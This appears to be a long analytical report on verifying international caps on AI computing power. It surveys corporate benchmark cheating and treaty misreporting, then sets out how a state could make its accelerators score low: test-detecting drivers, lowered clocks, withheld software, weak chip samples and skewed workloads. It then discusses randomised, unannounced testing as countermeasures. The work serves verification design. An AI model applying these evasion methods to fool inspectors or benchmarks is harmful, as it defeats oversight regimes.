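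| Version of the limiter | Cards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First, February 2021 | RTX 3060 | Nvidia's developer driver removed most of it in March 2021 |
| Second, from May 2021 | Revised RTX 3060, and the 3060 Ti, 3070, 3070 Ti, 3080 and 3080 Ti | NiceHash reached 70% of full mining speed in August 2021 and 100% in May 2022 |
| Third, 2022 | RTX 3050 and a 12 GB version of the 3080 | NiceHash reached 90% later in 2022 |

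The dates for the second version come from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022), which says that testers outside NiceHash confirmed the complete unlock. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* is the source for the last row. Mann (2022) says in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* that NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably so that Nvidia could not fix the weakness.

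On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. About a month later Nvidia removed the hashrate limiter from its drivers. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the driver's release notes did not mention the change.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti mined Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, at 75 MH/s with the old driver and more than 103 MH/s with the new one. The 37% gain is well short of the doubling that removing a 50% limit would suggest. The mining program may already have recovered some of the lost speed under the old driver.

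Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, judged that the limiter had somewhat reduced the cards' appeal to miners, although several mining programs broke it. The limiter delayed complete access to the second group of cards by about a year.

#### How close the likeness is

Nvidia's limiter is the best evidence that a chip company can make an accelerator recognise one kind of work and run it at half speed without affecting other work. The limit was in the drivers and firmware, so the hardware kept its full capacity and a new driver could restore full speed.

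A state would be in an easier position in one respect than Nvidia, which had to keep the unrestricted software away from the cards' owners and failed. A state that owned its accelerators would have both versions of the driver and could use the slow one when inspectors came. It would face a few inspectors, probably with limited access to the hardware, while Nvidia faced thousands of miners who each had a card to experiment on and money to gain.

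A driver would find it harder to recognise a rating test for AI chips than to recognise Ethereum mining. Mining looks unlike almost anything else a graphics card does, whereas a good rating test would look like AI training. A driver that slowed all large matrix multiplications would also slow the state's real work, so it would have to detect something specific to the test.

Nvidia also announced the limit in advance and, for some models, printed it on the box, because it wanted miners to know the cards were slow. A state seeking a low rating would have to keep such a limit secret.

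### Phones that slowed ordinary apps

Some phones have hidden slowdowns. Andrei Frumusanu's *Examining OnePlus' Performance Behaviour* (July 2021) described a OnePlus 9 Pro that did very well in ordinary benchmarks but very badly when he ran a benchmark inside a web browser.

The phone's processor had one very fast core, three medium ones and four small ones that save power. In Google's Chrome, the phone scored 61.5 on a test of web page speed, which ran only on the medium cores. When Frumusanu immediately repeated the test, the phone moved the work to the small cores and the score fell to 16.8. In a fresh installation of Vivaldi, a less popular browser, the same test used the fast core and scored 107, as it did on other phones with this processor.

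Frumusanu then read the phone's system logs and found a OnePlus service that changed the processor's behaviour when certain apps opened. To confirm it, he gave benchmarks the names of popular apps, reversing the usual trick of disguising a benchmark as an unknown program.

| Benchmark | Name it ran under | Speed compared with its normal run |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC (processor) | Chrome | 80% |
| SPEC (processor) | Twitter | 64% |
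| Geekbench 5 | Chrome or Twitter | About 80% |
| PCMark, writing test | LinkedIn | 66% |
| PCMark, data test | LinkedIn | 64% |

He found that the phone slowed more than 50 apps, including Microsoft Office, WhatsApp, YouTube and nearly all of OnePlus's own apps. It slowed Uber but not its smaller competitor Lyft, and it did not slow any benchmark he tried.

OnePlus slowed down the apps on a list and ran all other programs at full speed, whereas earlier phones had sped up listed benchmarks. A benchmark publisher who tested a private, renamed copy would have found nothing wrong, because the known benchmark and the unknown program ran equally fast.

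OnePlus said that customers had asked for better battery life and less heat after the phone went on sale in March, and that its engineers had since matched the processor's power to the needs of popular apps. Frumusanu replied that reviews published before the launch already showed the low browser scores. He accepted that the aim was probably to save power. In his browsing test the phone lasted 11.75 hours, against 13.98 hours for a Samsung phone that was not slowing its browser.

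The OnePlus phone therefore got its speed scores in one mode and its battery life in another, and buyers could not have both at once. Nobody noticed for more than three months, partly because the phone briefly sped up whenever the user touched the screen. Geekbench removed the OnePlus 9 and 9 Pro from its Android chart. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OnePlus confirms its latest phones throttle the performance of popular apps* (2021), it objected that the phones made decisions based on an app's identifier rather than its behavior.

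#### Samsung's Game Optimizing Service

Samsung's Galaxy phones had a Game Optimizing Service (GOS) meant to stop games from overheating the phone. In March 2022, soon after the Galaxy S22 went on sale, users found that GOS had a list of more than 10,000 apps, including Microsoft Office and Zoom. According to PhoneArena's *Geekbench delists four Galaxy S flagships because of Samsung's throttling behavior*, the list left out benchmarks such as 3DMark and Geekbench, and renamed copies of those benchmarks ran more slowly.

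Android Police also found a large drop in speed when it ran a test under the name of the game *Genshin Impact*. Geekbench permanently removed the S22 and three earlier generations of Galaxy S phones from its rankings, and later the Galaxy Tab S8 tablets. The ban stayed in place even after Samsung promised an update that would let users control the feature.

The size of the list probably overstates the effect. According to TechSpot (2022), Android Police found that GOS did not slow every app and took account of temperature and power use. GOS seems to have been able to manage any app on the list, but it went further with some games. After investigating for more than four years, Korea's Fair Trade Commission found that GOS imposed a fixed ceiling on processor speed for 82 games on the Galaxy S21 phones, 47 on the S22 phones and eight on the tablets.

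On a Galaxy S22, opening *PUBG: New State* cut the processor's top speed from 2.99 GHz to 0.94 GHz, 31% of the original, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *FTC hits Samsung with 20.1 billion won fine*. The limit applied as soon as the game started, even if the phone was cool, whereas ordinary heat control would have waited until the phone got warm.

On 27 October 2026 the commission announced a provisional fine of 20.1 billion won (about $15 million) against Samsung over its advertising. The Korea Times' *FTC to slap $15.1 mil. fine on Samsung Electronics* (2026) quotes slogans that promised "the ultimate mobile gaming experience" for devices whose limits Samsung had not disclosed. The commission's examiner had proposed a fine of up to 64.4 billion won, but the commissioners reduced it largely because Samsung had lifted the limits in March 2022. Samsung said that GOS let people play games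 stably for long periods and that it would contest the decision.

Customers brought eight lawsuits in Korea, the United States and Israel, and none ended with Samsung liable for damages. In June 2025, a Seoul court ruled that the advertising was misleading but dismissed the claims of more than 1,800 plaintiffs because they had not proved that they lost money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Galaxy S22 Consumers Lose First Trial in Class Action*.

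Both companies' software slowed real use but left the test fast, which is the reverse of what a state under a cap would want for its score. The same mechanism could work the other way with very little change. An engineer would put the rating test on the list of programs to slow down and leave the state's own training programs off it. Running a renamed copy of the rating test would expose the trick.

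### Intel's compiler and rivals' processors

A chip can also look slow because someone else's software uses it poorly. Intel sells a compiler for software that will run on both Intel processors and compatible ones from rivals such as AMD. The compiler can put several versions of the same routine into one program. When the program starts, a small piece of code called a dispatcher identifies the processor and picks a version.

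The fairest way for the dispatcher to choose a version of a routine is by the instructions the processor supports. Critics found that Intel's dispatcher also checked the maker's name that the processor reports, which is "GenuineIntel" for Intel's chips. A processor with any other name could get the slow, general version, even if it supported every instruction in the fast one.

In 2008 the news site Ars Technica tested a processor from VIA, a small competitor of Intel, and changed the name that the processor reported. When it reported Intel's name, its score in the memory section of PCMark 2005 rose by about 47%. This shows that the program reacted to the name, but it doesn't prove that Intel's compiler was the reason, because Ars Technica tested the finished program and not its source code.

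The US Federal Trade Commission sued Intel in December 2009 over its conduct against competitors, alleging among other things that Intel had redesigned its compiler in about 2003 in a way that reduced the performance of rivals' processors. Intel settled in August 2010 without admitting to breaking the law. The settlement required Intel to tell programmers that its compiler might optimise less for other makers' chips, and to pay up to $10 million to those who wanted to rebuild their programs with a different compiler.

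The case shows that a compiler can leave a capable processor running slow code while programmers, users and testers believe they are measuring the processor itself. But Intel stood to gain from making its competitors look slow, and those competitors had good reason to investigate. If a state used the same method to understate the performance of its own accelerators, nobody would complain on their behalf.

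The complaint was also more about unequal support for a rival's processors than about deliberately slowing them. A company can reasonably spend its effort on its own chips, and outsiders find it hard to tell neglect of a rival's processor from sabotage. A state under inspection could use the same ambiguity to defend itself.

### Warships under the naval treaties

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited warship tonnage, which gave states a reason to report low figures. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and other large warships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited individual battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000. Further treaties followed in London in 1930 and 1936, and Germany accepted limits through agreements with Britain from 1935.

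The unit was standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with her crew, guns and ammunition but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. The negotiators needed a common unit because navies had been measuring displacement in different ways. Because the unit left out fuel, a ship on an ordinary voyage never weighed her standard displacement, and an outsider who weighed her would have to estimate the fuel and subtract it.

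The treaties set up no inspections. Each government declared the displacement of its own ships, and several of the declarations were false.

| Ship | Declared (tons) | Actual, approximate (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia*, Italian cruiser | 10,000 | 11,700 | 17% |
| *Littorio*, Italian battleship | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% |
| *Bismarck*, German battleship | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |

Not every difference was a lie, since a ship's weight tends to change during construction and a navy could err in either direction. The American cruiser *Pensacola* weighed about 9,100 tons, some 900 below the limit. But the Italian and German designers tried to combine heavy guns, thick armour and high speed in ways the limits did not allow, and their governments continued to declare the treaty figures.

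Understating a ship's tonnage brings the same kind of gain as a low chip rating. Italy's allowance of 175,000 tons would have held five battleships at the declared 35,000 tons each, but only four at the actual 40,700. The caps on total tonnage expired at the end of 1936, before *Littorio* entered service, so Italy never used the difference to fit in a fifth battleship. It did get a stronger ship.

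Foreign navies had few chances to check a ship's weight. In August 1936 an explosion damaged *Gorizia* off Morocco, and she went for repairs to the British dockyard at Gibraltar, where the British could work out that she was well over the limit. A ship pushes aside her own weight in water, so anyone who can measure the hull and see how deep it sits can calculate what she weighs.

The warships resemble a state under a computing cap more closely than any chip or phone does, both in motive and in the kind of rule involved. But the governments lied on paper rather than cheating on a test, and the ships behaved the same whoever was watching. The closest equivalent for chips would be a false declaration of peak specification. Cheating on a throughput rating would require the hardware or its operators to perform differently while inspectors measured it.

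### Balance of Performance in motor racing

Some car races measure performance and then penalise speed. In sports car endurance racing, manufacturers enter very different cars. One might have a large engine in the front and another a small turbocharged engine behind the driver. To keep races close, the organisers adjust each model with extra weight, a limit on engine power or a smaller fuel tank, based on its speed in earlier tests and races. They call this system Balance of Performance.

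A team that goes slowly before an important race may therefore get a lighter handicap for that race. Racing people call this sandbagging. It needs no hidden software, because a driver can brake early or an engineer can choose a low-power engine setting.

The 2016 24-hour race at Le Mans produced a well-known dispute. Ford had returned with a new car, the GT, and in qualifying Ford and Ferrari were seconds a lap faster than their rivals in the same class. The organisers changed the handicaps between qualifying and the race, which was very unusual. They cut the Ford's engine boost, added weight to the Ferrari and allowed the Corvette and Aston Martin more air for their engines, but Ford still won the class.

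Rivals suspected that Ford had hidden its speed in earlier events, but nobody proved it. The car could also have been faster at Le Mans because new cars improve quickly in their first season and teams prepare specially for that race. The organisers could act without settling the question because they only had to decide how fast the car was.

Racing bodies also have rules against hiding pace, which let officials punish a manufacturer whose cars are faster in the race than in the data used to set the handicap. Earlier in 2016 the American series IMSA penalised Lamborghini under such rules after the 24-hour race at Daytona.

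This case is the closest in logic to a throughput rating because officials measure performance, a fast result brings a tighter limit, and the competitor controls how hard it tries. The rule against sandbagging also resembles comparing real use with test results, and under it the competitor bears the risk of an unexplained improvement.

Race officials have advantages that a verifier of AI chips would not. A team that wants to win has to show its real speed sooner or later, and it does so in public, with timing equipment along the track and recorders in the car. A state can train an AI model at full speed without anybody outside seeing how fast its chips are running. Even with all their data, race officials faced arguments about whether a team had been holding back.

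### Which elements have precedents

| What a state might do | Nearest precedent | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Make a chip recognise certain work and slow down | Nvidia's limiter | Nvidia announced it |
| Slow listed programs and run all others at full speed | OnePlus and Samsung phones | The test was off the list, so the score was too high |
| Run slow code on a capable chip | Intel's compiler, as alleged | A rival of the chip's maker controlled the compiler |
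| Understate a quantity that a treaty caps | *Gorizia*, *Littorio* and *Bismarck* | There was no performance test |
| Hold back in a measured run to get a looser limit | Sandbagging in motor racing | The competitor later has to perform in public |

None of these cases involves a chip that recognised an official test and slowed down to get a low rating, or a government that had to keep up a false measurement while foreign inspectors tested its equipment. Nvidia's engineers and the naval powers each did part of what such a scheme would require, but separately and for different reasons.

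The absence of such cases is weak evidence that states would not try, since no agreement has yet rewarded a low performance rating for a chip. The naval treaties and racing rules did reward low figures, and some parties soon lowered or understated theirs.

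## How a state could make its accelerators score low

There is no documented case of a state lowering the test scores of its AI chips, so any account of how one might do it is inference. It can draw on what makers of phones, cars and graphics cards have done, and on measurements of how fast ordinary AI chips run.

### The need for a rating gap

A state gains from a low score only if its chips have a rating gap, meaning they run faster when its own engineers use them than they did in the inspectors' test. If the chips are just as slow in use, the state may hold more of them under its cap, but it pays more for hardware, buildings and electricity than a rival with better chips and gets no more computing. Deliberately building a poor chip, or permanently disabling part of a good one, would therefore waste money.

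They also have to do it often. Suppose the state dares to run its chips at full speed only for a share f of the time because somebody might be measuring during the rest. Its capacity is then:

true capacity = C × (f × r_true + (1 − f) × r_test) / r_test

In the earlier example, with a cap C of 100,000, a true rating of 0.8 and a tested rating of 0.6, the state exceeds the cap by 33% if it always runs its chips at full speed, but by only 17% if it runs them at full speed half the time and at the tested speed the other half. A verifier who can watch the chips at work for part of the year therefore reduces the state's gain even without detecting any cheating.

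Rating chips by measured throughput has the drawback that a verifier must watch how the state uses them. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier enforcing a cap on owned computing power can ignore what the chips are doing, and only has to collect declarations and look for undeclared clusters. That works if computing power is calculated from the chip's design, but not if it is based on measured speed, which depends on how the state runs the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. A state with underrated chips could declare every one of them, keep them all in monitored buildings and still have more computing power than the cap is meant to allow.

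### Five ways to open a gap

A state has at least five ways to open a gap, and the nearest precedents for some of them are not very near.

| Method | Nearest precedent | Cost to the state | Who would have to know | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that recognises the test | Nvidia's mining limiter, Volkswagen's engine software | Engineering work, and the risk of slowing real jobs by mistake | The engineers who write it and their supervisors | Code with no other use |
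| Lower clock speed or power limit during the session | Race engineers choosing a low-power engine setting | Almost nothing | A few operators | Low power draw, uneven scores |
| Immature software, with a better version kept back | Intel's compiler, as its critics alleged | Keeping two versions apart | Compiler engineers and everybody who uses the better version | Version histories and dates, outside the test room |
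| The weakest chips from a production run | The dishwasher that laboratories tested in a form no customer received | Sorting the chips once | A few technicians | Other chips of the same model run faster |
| Test workloads that suit the state's chips badly | The truck-engine test that left out highway driving | Concessions elsewhere in the talks | A few negotiators and advisers | The negotiating record, and no broken rule |

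Software that recognises the test has the most precedents, and its main drawback is that it can misfire. Volkswagen's sometimes mistook ordinary driving for a test, and parts failed as a result. On an AI cluster, a misfire on one chip would slow the whole training job, because thousands of chips train a model in step and each step ends only when the slowest chip has finished. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Harvard, estimated that one H100 stuck at 1,200 MHz would lengthen a job's slower training steps by 7% to 18%, depending on which part of the model it was handling. Engineers could avoid misfires by making the software stricter about what it treats as a test, but it might then fail to recognise the official test, and the inspectors would record the chip's full speed.

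A state could lower its accelerators' clock speed during an inspection without any special software. Matrix multiplication speed closely tracks clock speed. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) measured a correlation of −0.97 between clock speed and running time on a Texas cluster of 416 identical GPUs. A slower clock also uses less power, which a meter could detect. Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia A100s whose clocks differed by 500 MHz differed in power draw by about 140 watts.

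The scores might also look odd, because slowing the arithmetic circuits should lower some tests much more than others. On the Texas cluster, identical chips differed by 22% when they trained an image-recognition model, which is limited by arithmetic, but by only 1% on PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages that is limited by memory. The state could blame normal variation between chips, though. Golden and colleagues recorded average clock speeds from about 945 to 1,980 MHz across 286,212 H100s running at full load. A single chip at 945 MHz would not prove tampering, but a whole test sample at that speed would need explaining.

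A state could hide the most performance by withholding its better software. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* covers a round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware. Nvidia reported that its GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized system, produced up to 2.7 times as much output per second with the language model DeepSeek-R1 as it had about six months before, on the same hardware. A state that kept a gain of that size secret could give inspectors the older software and hold 2.7 times its cap, at least for that kind of work.

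The 2.7-fold gain is Nvidia's own best case, for one model in one test setting. Intel's performance on unchanged hardware rose to as much as 1.18 times that of the previous round, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Even a factor of 1.18 would let a state keep an extra 18,000 H100-equivalents under a cap of 100,000, with almost no work, because the old version of the software already exists. The old version also contains nothing false, so an inspector would have to look for evidence in the dates on the newer version and the memories of people who use it. This makes held-back software the most attractive of the five methods, based on the evidence about the size of the gains. But the state has to install the better version throughout its data centres to benefit, so it can't confine the secret to a small team.

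A state would gain much less by submitting its weakest chips. Chips of the same model vary slightly in speed, and *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) notes that cluster operators can find their slow chips by benchmarking all of them. This is laborious with thousands of chips, but they need to do it only once because each chip's relative speed is stable. Sinha and colleagues found an average spread of 8% between the slow and fast ends of the normal range. If the range is symmetrical, chips from the slow end would take about 4% longer than a typical chip, which would give the state about 4% more capacity. The worst outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median chip, which would give it 50% more. But such chips are rare, and the state could submit a sample made up entirely of outliers only if the verifier let it choose the sample.

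A state could also get a low score by negotiating which tests the agreement uses. Suppose its chip has as much arithmetic capacity as an H100 but half the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip fetches data. Relative to the H100, the chip would score 0.5 on a test limited by memory bandwidth and 1.0 on a test limited by arithmetic. If the agreement uses one test of each kind and takes the geometric mean, the chip's rating is 0.71. A state that plans to run mostly arithmetic-heavy jobs would then get 41% more computing than the cap is meant to allow, even though every measurement is accurate.

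Because the H100 is the unit, a state with other chips would want tests on which the H100 does best, since those lower its own ratings. The other side would probably become suspicious if a Chinese delegation insisted on workloads tuned for Nvidia's hardware.

### The people who know the real speed

Arranging a low score takes few people, but many others may know that it is wrong. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the GPT-4 paper (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 in the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in the Gemini paper. Most of them would not know how fast the chips ran, but those who planned the training would, because they had to work out how long it would take.

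The state's obvious precaution is to hide the official rating from these engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and make regular private visits to an office that the verifier controls. An engineer who plans training runs using a figure of 0.8 would then notice a declared 0.6, even if nobody had told her about a scheme.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their reliability unclear, because a violator could restrict the secret to a small group of vetted and closely watched people. This caution seems right for a lowered power limit, which a handful of operators could manage. Interviews would work better for detecting held-back software, since everybody who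 uses the better version knows it exists.

Building the slowdown into the chip itself would involve far more people. A person with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of any change to an existing design, because it needs several layers of approval, leaves a paper trail and goes through physical tests for anomalies. A state that wants secrecy therefore has good reason to lower its scores through software, settings and the choice of samples instead of changing the chip.

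### Why a state is harder to catch than a vendor

Everyone caught cheating on benchmarks with phones, graphics cards and compilers was a company selling to the public. A state under inspection has protections that those companies lacked, including the chip maker's help.

In the car and phone cases, the regulator or reviewer faced one firm, sometimes helped by a supplier. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip vendor could collude with the inspected state, especially if the two are from the same country, and could publish false specifications. They therefore recommend that the verifier estimate a chip's theoretical speed independently. They also consider a harsher scenario in which the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data-centre operator and the user all work together against the verifier under government direction. Many of the computer-security experts they interviewed said this was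 unlike the threats they usually study. A security team can usually rely on at least one of those parties.

When chips are sold openly, other companies can also check the maker's scores. The Decoder reports that nine partners submitted MLPerf results on AMD's hardware that were within 4% of AMD's own. A government can prevent such comparisons by forbidding the export of its accelerators and barring their users from publishing measurements. A verifier's intelligence service might still obtain a chip, but without the current software stack it would measure only the low speed the state intended.

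Courts are also no help against a state that cheats. Volkswagen's plea agreement quotes internal emails because American prosecutors had power over the company, and Korea's competition regulator could investigate Samsung for four years. A government can classify the same kinds of documents and prosecute anyone who leaks them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and sovereignty problems out of their analysis but warn that these may become obstacles before any technical limit does.

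A state caught cheating also has more to lose than a phone maker that drops out of a ranking, because its rivals may leave the agreement and build without limit. Scher and Thiergart still assume that the main threat to an agreement comes from sophisticated states with ample resources, and a verifier has to plan for a state that expects not to be caught.

### One high reading against many low ones

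A single genuine reading of 0.8 shows that a rating of 0.6 is too low for that kind of work, because a chip can't exceed its own capability. But a reading of 0.6 could come from a chip that can do no better or from one that somebody is holding back. Repeating the test doesn't help if the state slows its chips whenever inspectors are present, since 4,400 readings of 0.6 are then no more informative than one. If the state instead slowed them on a random 90% of occasions, 44 tests would have a better than 99% chance of producing a fast reading, because 0.9^44 is just under 0.01. The usual benefit of a larger sample depends on the state not knowing when a reading will count, as in random, unannounced tests.

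A company can prove that its phone reaches a certain speed by running it at that speed, and reviewers only had to check whether ordinary programs ran as fast. A state with truly slow chips has to prove that they can't run faster, which no demonstration can do. It can only give the verifier more access. A state with something to hide would refuse that access, but so might an honest state with secrets to protect.

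High readings are also more credible from a capped state than from a vendor, because the state has no motive to fake them. But a verifier representing a rival government would have a motive to overrate the chip. It might favour a short burst at a speed the chip can't sustain; the REDMAGIC phone, for example, overheated in the stress test. Taking the highest of many short readings would also overrate a chip slightly even without any cheating, because speeds vary from run to run. Averaging speed over hours of sustained use, with the state's own engineers present, would address both problems.

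The chip's peak specification limits the uncertainty from above:

highest genuine reading ≤ r_true ≤ (peak / H100's peak) × (highest plausible utilisation / H100's utilisation on the same work)

Suppose a chip has the same peak as an H100 and its best reading is 0.6. If the H100 achieves 50% utilisation on that work and no chip could plausibly exceed 90%, the chip's true rating lies between 0.6 and 1.8. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the state's limit would be somewhere between 55,556 and 166,667 of these chips, which is a very wide range for a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest modelling in detail how efficiently a workload could run on a given chip. This would lower the upper bound, but they expect significant error to remain.

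### Honest reasons for a low score

A verifier who treated every gap as cheating would accuse innocent states, because chips of the same model can perform differently without any tampering. *PAL* (2024), a study of how to schedule work on GPU clusters, explains that manufacturing variation lets some chips run at higher clock speeds than others, and that each chip adjusts its speed to stay within its power and temperature limits. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* reports that the differences in performance are growing as transistors shrink.

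| Honest cause | Measured size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, same calculation repeated 1,000 times | 0.98% to 6.46% | Golden and colleagues |
| Identical chips, matrix multiplication | 1.64% to 14.04% | Golden and colleagues |
| Identical chips, several programs | 8% on average, up to 22% | Sinha and colleagues |
| Later software, Intel B60 | Up to 18% | The Decoder |
| Later software, Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | Up to 170% | StorageReview |

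Golden and colleagues measured more than 20,000 Nvidia chips, of four models, in production data centres. Sinha and colleagues collected 18,800 hours of data from five large clusters with Nvidia and AMD chips and three kinds of cooling.

A slow chip normally stays slow, a pattern that a deliberate slowdown would probably not reproduce. Sinha and colleagues got consistent results across days and times of day, and *GEM* (2026), which measured Amazon, AMD and Nvidia accelerators, found that the same chips were slowest and fastest whatever the batch size. *PACER* (2026), a paper on power management in AI chips, sums up earlier work as finding consistent differences between chips and very little variation within one, although Golden and colleagues' 6.46% shows that the variation within one chip is not always negligible. So if a verifier records the serial numbers and the same chips run a quarter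 faster a month later, manufacturing differences cannot be the reason.

Averaging also removes most of this variation. If speeds followed a bell curve, the range that Sinha and colleagues used would cover 99.3% of chips and span about 5.4 standard deviations. A spread of 8% then means a standard deviation of about 1.5%, and the average of 25 randomly chosen chips would typically fall within 0.3% of the fleet average. Even with a spread of 22%, the typical error would be about 0.8%. Chance in choosing the chips therefore can't explain why a state's chips score 0.6 in a proper sample and 0.8 in use.

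Temperature is a better excuse, because a hot data centre could lower the score of every chip in it without any cheating. Golden and colleagues found that when clock speeds changed during their repeated test, software temperature limits were responsible 76% of the time. They relied on the chips' records of the reason for each slowdown, but a verifier could do so only if it trusted the state's firmware.

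Better software is the hardest honest cause of a changed score to tell from cheating, because software is also the best way to cheat. A newly released chip will normally get faster as its engineers learn to use it. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* quotes Nvidia's Dave Salvator, who said constant software improvements give customers better performance even on older hardware. The H100 also gets faster this way, so a state's rating relative to it could fall even if the state's chips were as fast as ever, unless the agreement fixed the H100's score at a certain date.

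Whether a state cheated depends on when the better software became available. The state hid nothing if its engineers finished the software after the rating session, but if its data centres were already running it that day, the low score was deliberate, or at best careless. A verifier could ask every state to deposit a sealed, dated copy of the software it uses on the day its chips are rated, and open the copy only in a dispute. A dishonest state could deposit the old version, but that would put a false statement on record, which a single former employee could expose.

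Fair initial ratings don't give lasting protection, because every later improvement gives the state a new reason to understate its chips' performance. A state that had filled its cap with fairly rated chips and then made them 18% faster would have to switch off about 15% of them to stay within the cap. It could avoid this by not reporting the improvement, and the chips would then outperform their ratings without anybody having tampered with a test.

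## Randomised and unannounced workloads

Most ways of scoring low depend on the inspected state knowing beforehand what the verifier will run, when, and on which chips. Four safeguards take some of that knowledge away. The verifier can:

- draw the test workloads at random from a large family,
- keep the workloads secret until the test begins,
- test at unannounced times, in the data centre where the chips do their normal work, and
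- choose the chips to be tested.

Each safeguard stops some of the five ways to open a rating gap and leaves the others open.

| Way to score low | Random workloads | Secret workloads | Unannounced tests | Verifier chooses chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that recognises the test | Yes, if it looks for particular programs | Yes, until the state has seen the workload | Yes, if it looks for signs of a visit | No |
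| Lower clock speed or power limit | No | No | Yes, if operators have no time to react | No |
| Better software held back | No | No | Only if the test uses the software in daily use | No |
| Weakest chips | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ill-suited workloads | No, the state can bargain over the family | Yes, but the verifier may choose unfairly | No | No |

### What the verifier runs

To randomise workloads, the parties would agree on a generator, a public program that builds tests, instead of a list of tests. The generator uses a random number to set the number of layers in a neural network, the size of its tables, the batch size, the number format and so on. With six such settings and ten values for each, it can build a million workloads. Volkswagen's firmware could store an outline of each official driving schedule because there were only a few, but a chip's driver could not store a million workloads.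 The driver could still look for features that all the workloads share. But if the generator imitates ordinary AI training, a driver that reacts to those features will also slow the state's own jobs.

If the verifier alone picked the random number, it could keep trying numbers until it found a workload on which the state's chips did unusually well, and a state that picked it could look for one on which they did unusually badly. The standard solution in cryptography is for each side to secretly choose a long random number and give the other a cryptographic checksum of it. Both sides then reveal their numbers, check them against the checksums and feed the sum of the two numbers into the generator. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

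Drawing workloads at random adds error. The chip in the earlier example scores 0.5 on work limited by memory and 1.0 on work limited by arithmetic. If the family contains equal numbers of both kinds, the geometric mean of 100 random draws will typically miss the true figure by about 3.5%. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 1,200 draws, which at five minutes each is 100 hours of testing. Fixing how many workloads of each kind to run and randomising only their details is quicker. But then the parties have to agree on the proportions, and the state can bargain for a mix that makes its chips look slow.

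Randomising the test makes it harder to recognise but also less like real use, because nobody has tuned the random workload. A cluster whose owner has tuned it for one long training run could do better on that run than on any random test, without any cheating. Part of this difference cancels out, because the verifier runs the same untuned workload on an H100 to calculate the rating. Some of it remains if the H100's software handles unfamiliar programs well and the state's software needs tuning by hand.

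A single secret workload would also be hard to prepare for, and UL used a private copy of 3DMark to catch Huawei cheating. But UL ran its copy on phones it held. A verifier's program would run on the state's machines, where firmware could record it, so it would stay secret for only one test. The state also could not check beforehand that the program was fair or that it did not copy data. A public generator that builds the workload from a number nobody knows until the test avoids both problems. The state can study the family of workloads in advance, and afterwards it can rebuild the exact program from the number and compare it with the one that ran.

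### When the verifier tests

Arriving at a site unannounced does not by itself prevent cheating, because operators can lower the power limit on thousands of chips with one command before inspectors reach the machines. Going back to an older software stack takes longer, since running jobs have to stop and restart, but a few hours' notice would probably be enough.

Baker and colleagues discuss this problem for sensors that record a chip's power use. They suggest measuring at random times, or so often that lowering performance just before each measurement would be impractical. Either could work for throughput tests if nothing reveals the test as it starts. In a commercial data centre, the verifier could rent chips through an ordinary customer's account and run the test as one job among many. A government laboratory has no outside customers, so any job that does not come from its own researchers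 must be a test.

Permanently stationed inspectors would at least remove the warning that an inspector's arrival gives. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors start with continuous physical access to the chips. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice. The proposals were written to catch forbidden training runs, but resident inspectors could also run speed tests.

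An unannounced test can still miss software that the state is withholding. Even if inspectors arrive while the chips are running jobs built with the state's best compiler, the operators could compile the verifier's program with an older one. The verifier would have to insist on the compiler and libraries used for the jobs already running, and be able to tell whether it got them.

### How MLPerf polices its own results

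The MLPerf benchmark already uses some of these safeguards. Companies run its tests on their own machines and submit the results. In the tests of inference (running a trained model), a program called the load generator sends queries to the system and times the answers.

Under the rules MLPerf (2019) set for its first inference tests, a system should not "detect and behave differently for benchmarks", which covers slowing down as well as speeding up. The rules also prohibit building information about the test data into the software.

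The load generator chooses its queries using a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. MLPerf releases the seed a week before the deadline, so nobody can tune a system to the sequence for longer than that. Submitters know the neural networks much earlier because, according to MLPerf's submission rules, the inference group expects to freeze its models 14 weeks before the deadline and its code nine weeks before. The seed therefore randomises the queries but not the workload, so it would not hinder a driver that recognised the model.

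Submitters of comparable results must also run compliance tests and include the logs, which MLCommons' *Submission Generation*, a guide from the consortium behind MLPerf, lists among the contents of a submission. The tests differ by model:

- TEST01 checks answers. The load generator normally discards them during a speed run, but in this test it records a random selection and compares them with those from a separate accuracy run. A system that gives careless answers when only speed counts will fail.
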